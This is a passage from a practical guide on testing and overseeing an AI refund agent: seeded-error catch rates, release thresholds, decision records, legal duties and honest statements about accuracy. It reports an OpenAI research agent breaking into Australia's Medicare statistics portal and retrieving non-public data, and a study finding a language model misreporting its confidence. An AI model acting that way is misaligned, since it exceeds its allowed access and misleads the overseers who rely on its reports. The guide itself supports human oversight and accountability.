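The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If the same clerks corrected 72 real errors among the 6,000 approvals that month, the agent probably made about 120 (72 ÷ 0.6), and they missed about 48. The estimate is valid only if the seeded errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

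Seeded errors can easily give a misleading catch rate if their mix differs from that of real errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Suppose refund clerks caught 82% of wrong sums and 31% of misapplied rules, as participants did in a study by Beck and colleagues. If the retailer seeded equal numbers of both errors, it would measure a catch rate of about 57%. But if nine out of ten real errors were misapplied rules, the true rate would be about 36%, slightly too low for reviewing every claim to pay for itself. The retailer should therefore seed copies of mistakes the agent made in the trial, in roughly the same proportions, and report the catch rate for each type.

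The test also needs enough seeded errors. If clerks catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–70%.

A seeded error must never reach a customer. The retailer can use altered copies of old claims and set the payment tool to block them whatever the clerk decides. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the prompt text its testers saw.

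Too many seeded errors would distort the measurement. Adding 100 seeded errors to 6,000 approvals with a 2% error rate raises the share of wrong decisions to 3.6%, which may make clerks more alert than usual. Dissanayake and colleagues found some sign of this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after seeing an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be weaker than it looks. If it is real, spreading seeded errors through the month could improve the reviewing as well as measure it, though the benefit might wear off quickly.

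Telling clerks what they missed may help too. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed. Participants had fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round, and they fixed 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

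In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, in the work that reviewers check. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also recommend watching for falling review times and fewer disagreements with the agent. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it doesn't show how well these measures work together.

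Review time is a particularly uncertain sign of review quality. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. In the emissions study, participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly. A sudden fall in review time is a good reason to look more closely, but a minimum time per claim might only make clerks wait before they click.

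As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge individual employees. Clerks who worry about being judged may start hunting for seeded errors and neglect the rest of the job. The retailer should tell clerks that some claims contain seeded errors, without revealing which ones, and keep the results out of pay decisions.

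### Writing a requirement that can be tested

"A human will oversee all important decisions" is as vague as "escalates where appropriate". A testable version specifies who reviews which decisions, what information and how much time they have, what power they have to intervene, and how many errors they must catch.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who | A clerk who has settled at least 200 refunds without the agent and has no target for the number of approvals. |
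| What | Every escalated claim, payment of $100 or more and refusal, before it takes effect. Also 300 other payments a month, drawn at random and checked before the evening payment run. |
| Information | The customer's messages, the photograph, the order record and the policy rule, directly from the original systems. In an audit, the clerk records a decision before seeing the agent's. |
| Time | An average of three minutes for an approval and six for an escalation or audit, for at most two hours without a break. Unreviewed claims wait. |
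| Power | The clerk can change the sum, reverse the decision or switch off the payment tool without asking a manager. |
| Catch rate | At least 50 of 100 seeded errors each month, with separate results for each type of error. |

A clerk who has never settled a claim alone may not recognize a wrong decision. In the programming study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The retailer could keep its clerks in practice by having each of them settle some claims every week without the agent.

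A reviewer who spends three minutes on each approval makes 40 decisions in two hours. That is below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst, but nobody has established a safe number for refunds. The retailer could compare reviewers' catch rates early and late in a shift and shorten the two-hour limit if the rate falls.

The threshold of 50 allows for chance. A team that catches 60% of errors on average would reach it in about 98% of months, while a team that catches 40% would reach it in about 3%. If the threshold were 60, the better team would miss it nearly half the time.

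*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends a manageable caseload, reviewers with the authority and independence to challenge decisions, and a log of every decision they override, with the reason. It also suggests a fallback, such as a return to manual processing, in case reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system. For the retailer, this means keeping enough trained clerks to take over the agent's claims, or accepting that customers will wait.

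If the team misses its catch rate, the retailer could cut the number of approvals, move simple checks to software or explain the policy rules that clerks keep missing, then test again with new seeded errors. The retailer shouldn't give the agent any extra autonomy that depends on the reviews until the team passes.

The power to stop the agent also needs testing. Once a month, a manager could ask a clerk, without warning, to switch off the payment tool while the agent is working. The manager would time the shutdown and check the ledger for further payments.

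## Deciding whether to deploy and meeting official requirements

The furniture retailer now has its trial results, a plan for who approves what, and a measure of how often its clerks catch the agent's errors. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent goes live. Otherwise it may go live by default, because the pilot is already running and leaving it on takes less effort than switching it off.

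A release threshold is a measured result, fixed in advance, that an agent must reach before an organisation deploys it or gives it more autonomy. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and says they should depend on the setting. A customer service agent that handles money needs higher consistency and safety scores than a research assistant that only staff use. The response gives no figures for these scores, so each organisation has to set its own based on what the agent's errors cost.

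### What the decision needs

Each threshold should include a number, the sample it is based on, and the consequence if the agent misses it. People often leave out the consequence, and a team that chooses one after seeing the results will probably choose a mild one.

Some limits should be absolute. The retailer might accept a slower agent that makes fewer mistakes, but it should never accept payments made without a required approval in exchange for speed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which responds to draft guidance on benchmark tests, recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. The retailer could put the trial's five most expensive mistakes on the first page of the results. A trial can't show that a disaster is rare enough, so each absolute limit also needs a technical restriction to enforce it.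 According to IMDA, the drug company MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't allow the highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

One named person should decide whether to deploy the agent, preferably someone who will answer for the consequences and didn't build it. At PwC Singapore, a "use case owner" is accountable for how staff use an agent system that drafts reports, while separate teams build it and advise on its risks. The retailer's equivalent is the head of customer service. Others can advise, but if six managers approve a release jointly, each may assume that another has read the results. By signing, the owner accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards, but doesn't certify that the agent is safe.

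The owner can also approve a narrower release. IMDA suggests limiting who uses the agent first, which tools it can call or which systems it can reach. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, applied all three limits when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use the agents, only on low-risk systems, and the agents could not connect to outside tools through MCP, a common protocol. GovTech is now extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

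A limited release needs a condition for lifting its limits. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has employees check outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them, and expects to drop this control as the agent improves. Unless that decision depends on a measured result, the company could drop the control when employees are busy, even if the agent hasn't improved.

Finally, the record should include any dissent in the objector's own words, along with a description of the evidence that would prove the objector right. The team can then look for that evidence after launch.

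### The refund agent's decision record

Everything in this record is invented, including the people and dates. The retailer set the thresholds on 2 February, carried out the shadow run from 16 to 24 February and ran the live pilot in March.

| Threshold | Required | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | At most 33 in 3,000 shadow-run claims | 27 | Yes |
| Wrong refusals | At most 8 in 3,000 shadow-run claims | 12 | **No** |
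| Payments without a required approval (absolute limit) | None in the pilot or in 40 deliberate attempts | None | Yes |
| Same decision in all five runs | At least 590 of 600 past claims | 594 | Yes |
| Eligible claims under $100 passed to clerks | At most 15% | 8% | Yes |
| Computing cost per request | At most $0.50 | $0.43 at most | Yes |
| Seeded errors that clerks caught | At least 50 of 100 | 58 | Yes |
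| Switching off the payment tool | Within a minute, with no later payments | 20 seconds, none | Yes |

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Narrower release. The agent may pay claims under $100 and prepare larger payments for approval. It may not refuse claims. |
| Consequence of the missed threshold | The agent hands every claim it would refuse to a clerk, who decides without seeing its view. This continues until it meets the same limit on 3,000 new claims. |
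| Rollout | A random quarter of claims for four weeks, then all of them. Unapproved payments can't exceed $10,000 a day in total. |
| Reasons to stop | One payment without a required approval, or nine wrong payments in a monthly audit of 300. |
| Risk accepted | Up to 150 wrong payments a month, costing about $30,000. |
| Dissent | M. Osei, accounts: "Nine quiet days in February tell us little about Christmas returns." A rise in wrong payments in December would support this. |
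| Expiry | The agent's access to the payment tool ends on 30 September. Renewal requires a separate test on last winter's claims. |
| Decided by | R. Hughes, head of customer service, 7 April. |

The agent wrongly recommended refusing 12 of 3,000 claims, missing the threshold of eight. That error rate of 0.4% is below the retailer's limit of 0.5%, but with 12 errors in a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.65%. The threshold was eight to allow for this uncertainty. The agent also recommended refusing only 180 claims, so one in 15 of its refusals was wrong. The overall rate looks small because it includes the many claims the agent rightly paid.

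As a result, clerks will have to decide roughly 600 claims a month from scratch, at six minutes each instead of the three they would need to approve a recommendation. That adds 30 hours to the 410 the retailer had planned, which still fits within the 480 hours its four clerks have. If the total exceeded 480 hours, Hughes would have to hire another clerk or give the agent fewer claims.

The audit limit allows for chance variation between samples. If an agent made 1.5% of its payments in error, a monthly sample of 300 payments would contain nine or more errors only about 4% of the time.

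### What other organisations allow

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its readers and panel members about whether they let agents change live systems without human review. Its August 2026 survey had 140 respondents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Of these organisations, 56% either allowed some changes based on automated tests alone or were working towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The 32% that already allowed such changes did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

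It isn't clear how much of this fall is real. The respondents chose to take part, and each month's group was separate, so the survey didn't follow the same companies over time. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of the August group and 44% of the July one. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the change isn't simply due to the different mix. But the two sets of decision-makers could differ in other ways, such as industry or company size.

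Other answers give more reason for caution. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, remarkably fast adoption if the two groups of respondents were alike. The share who expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability went from 31% to 30%. In an earlier round of the survey, republished by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards allowing them, although that figure may cover a different set of respondents. The changes between rounds could be largely due to differences in who responded.

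The survey also asked about failures in the past 12 months. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This is a share of respondents, not of tested agents, so a company with one failure in 50 releases counts the same as a company whose only release failed. The survey has no comparison with untested systems, so the result doesn't show that testing is useless. The result still supports deciding before launch what would make the retailer stop the agent.

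### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems and haven't taken effect yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the legal news site National Law Review reports. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
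- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The law firm Cobalt lists medical devices, machinery, lifts, radio equipment and vehicles.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

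Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

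Neither article sets a catch rate, so it isn't yet clear what a regulator will accept as effective oversight. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

The refund agent probably falls outside both articles, because refunds aren't among the listed uses. If the retailer later let the agent decide which customers could buy a sofa on credit, the agent would probably be a high-risk system. The retailer should therefore state in the decision record that a new use is a reason to check the law again.

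Providers and deployers of AI systems in the EU must already take measures to develop AI literacy among the staff who operate them, whether or not the system is high-risk. Consumer law also covers what an agent does on a company's behalf. Princeton's response to NIST cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's incorrect statement that a passenger could claim a discount after his flight. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the retailer would be unwise to count on a different outcome.

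### Voluntary guidance

Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. Before deployment, IMDA recommends that an organisation assess how likely and severe harm could be, restrict the agent's access, decide which actions need approval, and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It also recommends testing the whole workflow, with repeated runs, to check whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy, calls the right tools and handles errors.

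One of IMDA's case studies shows why tests should cover an agent's whole workflow. Google and several Singapore government bodies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning records sometimes contained the assumption that it had to use all the information it received. A test that only checked whether each form was complete would have missed the unneeded details.

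IMDA also asks organisations to define what triggers a new review, such as a model update, a change in the business, worse performance or a new legal requirement. It allows a lighter review for small changes such as refined instructions, though even these can make the trial's results outdated.

In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to produce voluntary guidelines that inform industry standards, and supports research on how agents prove their identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in NIST's series on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage, and is taking comments on the draft until 18 December. None of these publications sets a minimum score for the retailer's refund agent.

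The most practical of the new American documents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, the NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It uses the term "super intelligence" but defines an agent much as NIST did earlier in the year.

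The retailer could adopt the practice of verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. If the refund agent ever found a way around the $100 limit, somebody would have to close the gap and repeat the 40 deliberate attempts before turning the agent back on.

Princeton's two submissions to NIST have no official force. They recommend that NIST standardise tests that use repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults, and publish guidance on how much reliability different settings need. Their approach is based on a set of industrial standards that tie the permitted probability of failure, and the rigour of development, to how dangerous a failure would be. If NIST adopted these recommendations, a retailer could start from a published reliability range for payment agents instead of deriving every threshold itself.

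### Approval rules or measured outcomes

An official requirement, or a company's own policy, can take two forms. A fixed approval rule requires a person to approve certain actions, such as every refund of $100 or more. An outcome requirement sets a result, such as at most 0.5% wrong refusals, and lets the organisation choose how to achieve it.

Approval rules are easier to enforce because an inspector can check the log for approvals without knowing any statistics, and before anyone has come to harm. The rules also suit actions whose failures are too rare or too severe to measure. Small companies may have little choice but to use them, since a shop with 100 refund requests a month would need about six months without a single wrong refusal to support the 0.5% limit.

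A company can comply with an approval rule yet prevent few errors, as the low catch rates in Anthropic's study of programmers suggest. Approvals also take more work as the number of actions grows, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. If a rule was written for an older agent, clerks may also spend time on checks that the current agent no longer needs.

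Outcome requirements avoid these problems because they concern the errors themselves. The retailer can use software checks if they catch more wrong payments than clerks do, and it can drop checks it no longer needs if a new model makes fewer errors. But somebody has to establish which decisions were wrong, which is hardest for refusals that nobody disputes. A company can also choose easy test cases, and its test results may no longer hold after the next model update.

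Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can measure the outcome before the harm becomes unacceptable. The retailer can do this for $30 refunds, so an outcome requirement makes sense there. It can't do this for deleting order records, and denying access gives stronger protection than an approval rule. Large payments fall in between, so the retailer should keep the approval rule but also require approvers to catch a minimum share of bad payments.

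### How the process goes wrong

If a team lowers the threshold after seeing the results, a written record makes the change fairly easy to spot. Regrading can have the same effect and is harder to notice. Suppose a project manager reviews the 12 wrong refusals and decides that four were debatable. The agent now has eight errors and passes under the original threshold. Rechecking is reasonable, because the original grades may contain mistakes. But if the team rechecks only the failures, its corrections can only help the agent. The team should mix the failures with claims that the agent seemed to get right and give them all to someone who doesn't know which are which.

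A pilot can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The retailer planned for a clerk to approve every payment during March. By May, the clerks could be busy and somebody might suggest checking only the unusual claims. By July, the agent could be paying without approval, under permissions that were meant to be temporary. Because a calendar reminder is easy to ignore, the refund agent's access to the payment tool expires on a set date, and the agent stops paying unless someone renews that access. IMDA also recommends limiting an agent's permissions to a set time or session.

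Temporary exceptions add up in a similar way. A manager raises the $100 limit to $150 to clear a backlog, then leaves it there because nothing went wrong. The trial never tested payments of that size without approval. The simplest protection is to let only the owner change the limit and to have the software restore the old limit after a week.

Another danger is announcing a launch date before the evidence is available. If the retailer has already told shareholders that the agent will start in April, people will be embarrassed by a missed threshold and want to explain it away. It is safer to announce the date of the decision first, and the launch date only after the decision is made.

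The process can also be too strict. A manager who demands no errors will never approve the agent, even if the clerks make more mistakes than it does. Customers then still suffer from the clerks' errors, and nobody has to formally accept responsibility for them. The decision record should therefore list the clerks' error rates beside the agent's, and somebody should sign any decision not to deploy it.

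## Telling each group what to expect and revising it after launch

The furniture retailer has approved its refund agent for limited use, but most of the people concerned don't know this yet. Executives may remember only the demonstration, and customers may not know that an agent will read their claims. The retailer can now use measured figures (all invented for this example, as before) to tell them what to expect.

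### Calibrated trust

People have calibrated trust in a system when they rely on it as much as its abilities justify. This differs from the calibration of an agent, which concerns the agent's stated confidence. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. A clerk who approves a $240 payment without opening the photograph is misusing the refund agent. Rechecking every delivery date when the agent hasn't got one wrong in months would be disuse.

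The same clerk could easily make both mistakes, because the agent may be better at checking dates than at judging damage. A single accuracy figure can't correct both.

*Trust in Automation* explains that people respond to technology socially and rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully. Clerks can't fully understand how the model reaches a decision, so they will go by their impressions unless the retailer gives them a better basis for trust.

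### How people form and change their expectations

In an early experiment, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019, *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*) tested three ways of preparing people for an imperfect email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. They found that people expected about 75% accuracy, so they set the assistant to be right only half the time. The three methods were a gauge showing 50% accuracy, example sentences showing how the assistant classified each one, and a slider that made it flag more or fewer emails.

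In the first study, people who saw the gauge expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among those who didn't. The gauge lowered expectations, but they were still well above the 50% it showed.

In the second study, 325 people handled 20 emails each. Both versions of the assistant made ten mistakes, but users thought the version that mostly raised false alarms was about 71% accurate and the version that mostly missed real requests was about 58% accurate. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that a false alarm is easy to ignore, while a missed request leaves the user with more work. Preparing users raised their acceptance of the version that mostly missed requests from 4.6 to 5.2 out of 7, but had no significant effect for the version that mostly raised false alarms.

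Acceptance differs from calibrated trust, since a company can persuade people to accept a tool they should reject. The assistant also only highlighted text, whereas a refund agent moves money. Still, the retailer should say which kind of error a figure refers to, because a customer will notice a wrong refusal much sooner than an undeserved payment.

More recent evidence suggests that a first description can still influence people's opinion of a model after they have used it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use one of six chat models to recreate an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person read a page describing either the model they would use, a better one or a worse one. After the three tasks, the groups' ratings had moved closer together, but people who had read about a better model still had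 a better impression of the one they used. The description made no measurable difference to the quality of their work.

Overselling the refund agent would therefore probably win the retailer some goodwill without improving decisions. It would also make surveys of clerks' satisfaction less useful, because the results would partly reflect what managers had told them about the agent. The study covered a single session with chat models, none newer than GPT-5, so it doesn't show how long the effect would last among people who work with an agent every day.

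Using an AI system corrects a wrong impression of it much better when people find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The adviser was told to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

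A clerk who approves a refund and never learns whether it was correct is in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback. This is another reason to show clerks the seeded errors they missed and the results of audits.

People may still revise their expectations too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. As participants saw results, they revised their estimates of its accuracy at about half the rate required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

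Suppose a clerk expects the agent to be right 90% of the time, and is as confident of this as if they had seen it get nine out of ten claims right. The agent then gets five of the next ten claims wrong. Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 70%, because the combined record is 14 right out of 20. A clerk who adjusted only half as far would still expect 80%.

Biswas and colleagues also found that opinions carried over from one task to the next. Participants whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Clerks who see the agent look up orders perfectly may therefore expect too much of it when it judges damage.

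In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. Their trust varied by task: they gave it wide freedom for advice but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to others. This only appears to contradict the previous finding, because somebody can have one general opinion of an agent's accuracy and still want more control where a mistake would be more serious. The students also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they considered the result a success. The refund agent should therefore show customers the item and the amount before it pays.

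A general warning is the easiest measure to add, but it seems to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle wrong answers from AI. In one trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, and in another study it helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. The evidence is limited, but it favours specific warnings, such as "check the photograph when an order has two similar tables", over general ones like "AI can make mistakes".

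The retailer should take its figures from its own tests, not from the agent's stated confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested a current language model in a delegation game and found that it misreported its confidence in nearly every situation, even when the researchers' design ensured that its underlying estimates were accurate. Rabanser and colleagues say it is still unclear whether measured figures lead to better-calibrated trust than an agent's own statements. The retailer should therefore ask a few clerks and customers what they expect after reading its statements, and rewrite any that they misunderstand.

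### Three statements and a misleading one

Each statement should give a frequency, a typical failure, the source of the figures and the date they lapse. The rest depends on what the reader has to do. The retailer might tell its executives:

> The agent pays refunds under $100 and prepares larger ones for a clerk. In a February test on 3,000 claims, it wrongly decided to pay in about 9 of every 1,000, and the true rate could be as high as 12. At 10,000 requests a month, we expect about 90 such mistakes, which would cost $18,000 if clerks caught none of them. Most involve damage that the policy excludes. The agent should save at most 560 of the 1,000 hours that clerks would otherwise spend on refunds. These figures expire on 30 September, or earlier if we change the agent or the policy, and they don't cover Christmas returns.

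Reviewers need to know what a mistake looks like and how rarely they will see one:

> Every payment of $100 or more needs your approval. About one in 100 will be wrong, so you may work for several hours without seeing a mistake. The most common mistake is offering the right sum for damage that the policy excludes, such as a furniture leg that the customer broke during assembly. Look at the photograph and the policy rule before the sum. If the agent would refuse a claim, you will decide it without seeing the agent's view. We have planted errors in some claims. The team caught 58 of 100 planted errors in the last test, and we will show you the ones you missed. The one-in-100 error rate comes from February's test and is valid until 30 September, or until the agent changes if that is sooner.

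Customers have less reason to care about the retailer's costs:

> An AI agent will read your claim. It can pay refunds under $100, but a person approves larger ones. In a February test on 3,000 claims, the agent would have wrongly refused 12, so only a person can refuse a claim. The agent sometimes confuses similar items in the same order, so please check the item and the amount before you accept. You can reply "person" at any time to reach our staff. We will update this notice by 30 September, or sooner if the agent changes.

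A marketing department might prefer to say, "Our AI agent resolves refunds with 99% accuracy and human oversight at every step." The percentage is almost defensible, because the agent made 39 wrong decisions in 3,000 claims, an accuracy of 98.7%. But the agent settles fewer than four in ten claims without a clerk. Nobody checks most of the small payments before they go out, and clerks miss many errors in the larger ones. The sentence also has no date, so the company could keep using it after the agent had changed completely.

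### What overstatement has cost

In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app used AI to complete online purchases without human intervention, except in some unusual cases. According to prosecutors, the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. They also say Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it.

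Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly on the strength of these claims. The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing Related Securities Fraud* (2025) reports investor losses in the tens of millions of dollars and a parallel civil suit by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law presumes him innocent unless prosecutors prove the criminal charges.

An honest company could still overstate its automation. If the retailer's software counts every claim the agent opens as "handled" by the agent, the total will include claims that a clerk later decided from scratch. The retailer should count a claim as automated only if nobody had to decide, correct or approve it.

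The penalties can also be smaller. Blanchard and colleagues mention DoNotPay, which faced a $193,000 penalty from the US Federal Trade Commission for claiming without evidence in its marketing that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. The Commission issued its final order in January 2025.

Blanchard and colleagues explain that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 chatbot ruling, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. The airline was still liable even though correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. The retailer therefore shouldn't expect a disclaimer on one page to excuse a wrong answer on another. If the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the retailer should be ready to pay it.

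### Telling people promptly when something goes wrong

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

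| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
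| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. SBS News reports in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. But the delay in disclosure became a scandal itself, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious that it had taken months.

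OpenAI sent the email 29 days after recording the incident. It may have needed time to find the breach, since its review covered billions of runs, but that doesn't explain the delay after the incident was recorded. A first notice can state what is known, what isn't, and when the next update will come.

Some of the delay happened in Australia. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Government staff later worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The retailer and its supplier should therefore exchange the names of people who can act at any hour and agree on who tells customers.

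If the refund agent shows one customer another's address, the retailer should tell the person whose address it was without waiting for a full explanation, because that person may need to take precautions. It should say what information got out, who saw it and whom to call. It should also promise a second message by a stated date, even if there is nothing new to report. For a mistaken $5 overpayment, a correction on the customer's receipt would be enough.

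### Changing the agent's autonomy and the statements together

When the retailer changes what the agent may do, it also has to update what it says about the agent. The retailer can set out the main cases before launch.

| Event | What happens to the agent | What people hear |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, tool or type of claim | The old version keeps working while the new one goes through the trial. If there is no old version, clerks approve every payment. | The old figures don't apply to the new version |
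| Good results on one type of claim | The owner of the release decision may raise one limit for that type | New figures, before the limit changes |
| A payment without a required approval | A clerk switches off the payment tool until somebody closes the gap and repeats the 40 deliberate attempts | Executives and clerks hear the same day, and affected customers as soon as the retailer identifies them |
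| At least 32 errors in an audit of 1,000 decisions | Clerks approve small payments again until the team finds the cause | The new error rate and any expected delays |

Any clerk can reduce the agent's autonomy immediately, but only the owner can increase it. A mistaken increase could cost money every day until somebody notices, which is worse than losing some hours of work to a mistaken shutdown.

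Rabanser and colleagues suggest that people could fully delegate tasks on which an agent is consistent and safe, and keep human checkpoints where it is unpredictable. To raise the $100 limit to $150, the retailer would need results for claims between those two sums. It can collect them without extra risk, because the agent already prepares these payments for clerks to approve. But a clerk's approval doesn't prove that a payment was right, so an auditor should decide each claim independently. As in the trial, 199 claims without a wrong payment would support the 1.5% limit on wrong payments. The retailer might still want a stricter one, since each mistake would cost more.

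The audit threshold in the table allows for chance. If the agent gets 2% of decisions wrong, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 20 errors. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number typically varies between samples, is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

A result of 25 errors is just over one standard deviation above 20. An unchanged agent would produce at least that many about 15% of the time, so the retailer shouldn't announce that the agent has got worse. A result of 32 is 2.7 standard deviations above 20, and an unchanged agent would reach it in fewer than one audit in 100, so the retailer should act on it.

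The threshold is much better at detecting large changes than small ones. If the error rate doubled to 4%, an audit would find at least 32 errors about 92% of the time. If it rose to 3%, the retailer would be making 100 more mistakes a month, but an audit would find that many errors only 38% of the time. Several audits in a row with 27 or 28 errors should therefore prompt an investigation even if none reaches 32.

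At six minutes a decision, each audit takes 100 hours. The retailer could run one every three months, which would add about 33 hours a month to the 440 its clerks already spend on reviews and stay within the 480 they have. The smaller monthly audit of 300 payments would continue in between.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If 15 of the 32 errors come from the same misreading of the gift-card rule, the retailer can send gift-card claims to clerks and change nothing else. A count as low as eight also needs checking, because it could mean that the agent has improved or that the auditors have become careless. Seeded errors would help to tell which.

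The retailer must also have enough staff to carry out its response. Approving all 4,000 small claims a month, at three minutes each, would take clerks 200 hours they don't have. The retailer needs either two more trained clerks on call or a notice telling customers that refunds will take longer.

Since people revise their opinions slowly, a correction should begin with what has changed and go to everyone who received the old statement. If the supplier replaced the model in July, for example, the retailer might write to its clerks:

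> The agent uses a new model from today. February's error rate no longer applies, and we don't have a new one yet. Until 31 July, please approve every payment, including those under $100. In early tests, the new model reads dark photographs better but has twice confused two orders from the same customer, so check the order number first. We will send new figures by 1 August.
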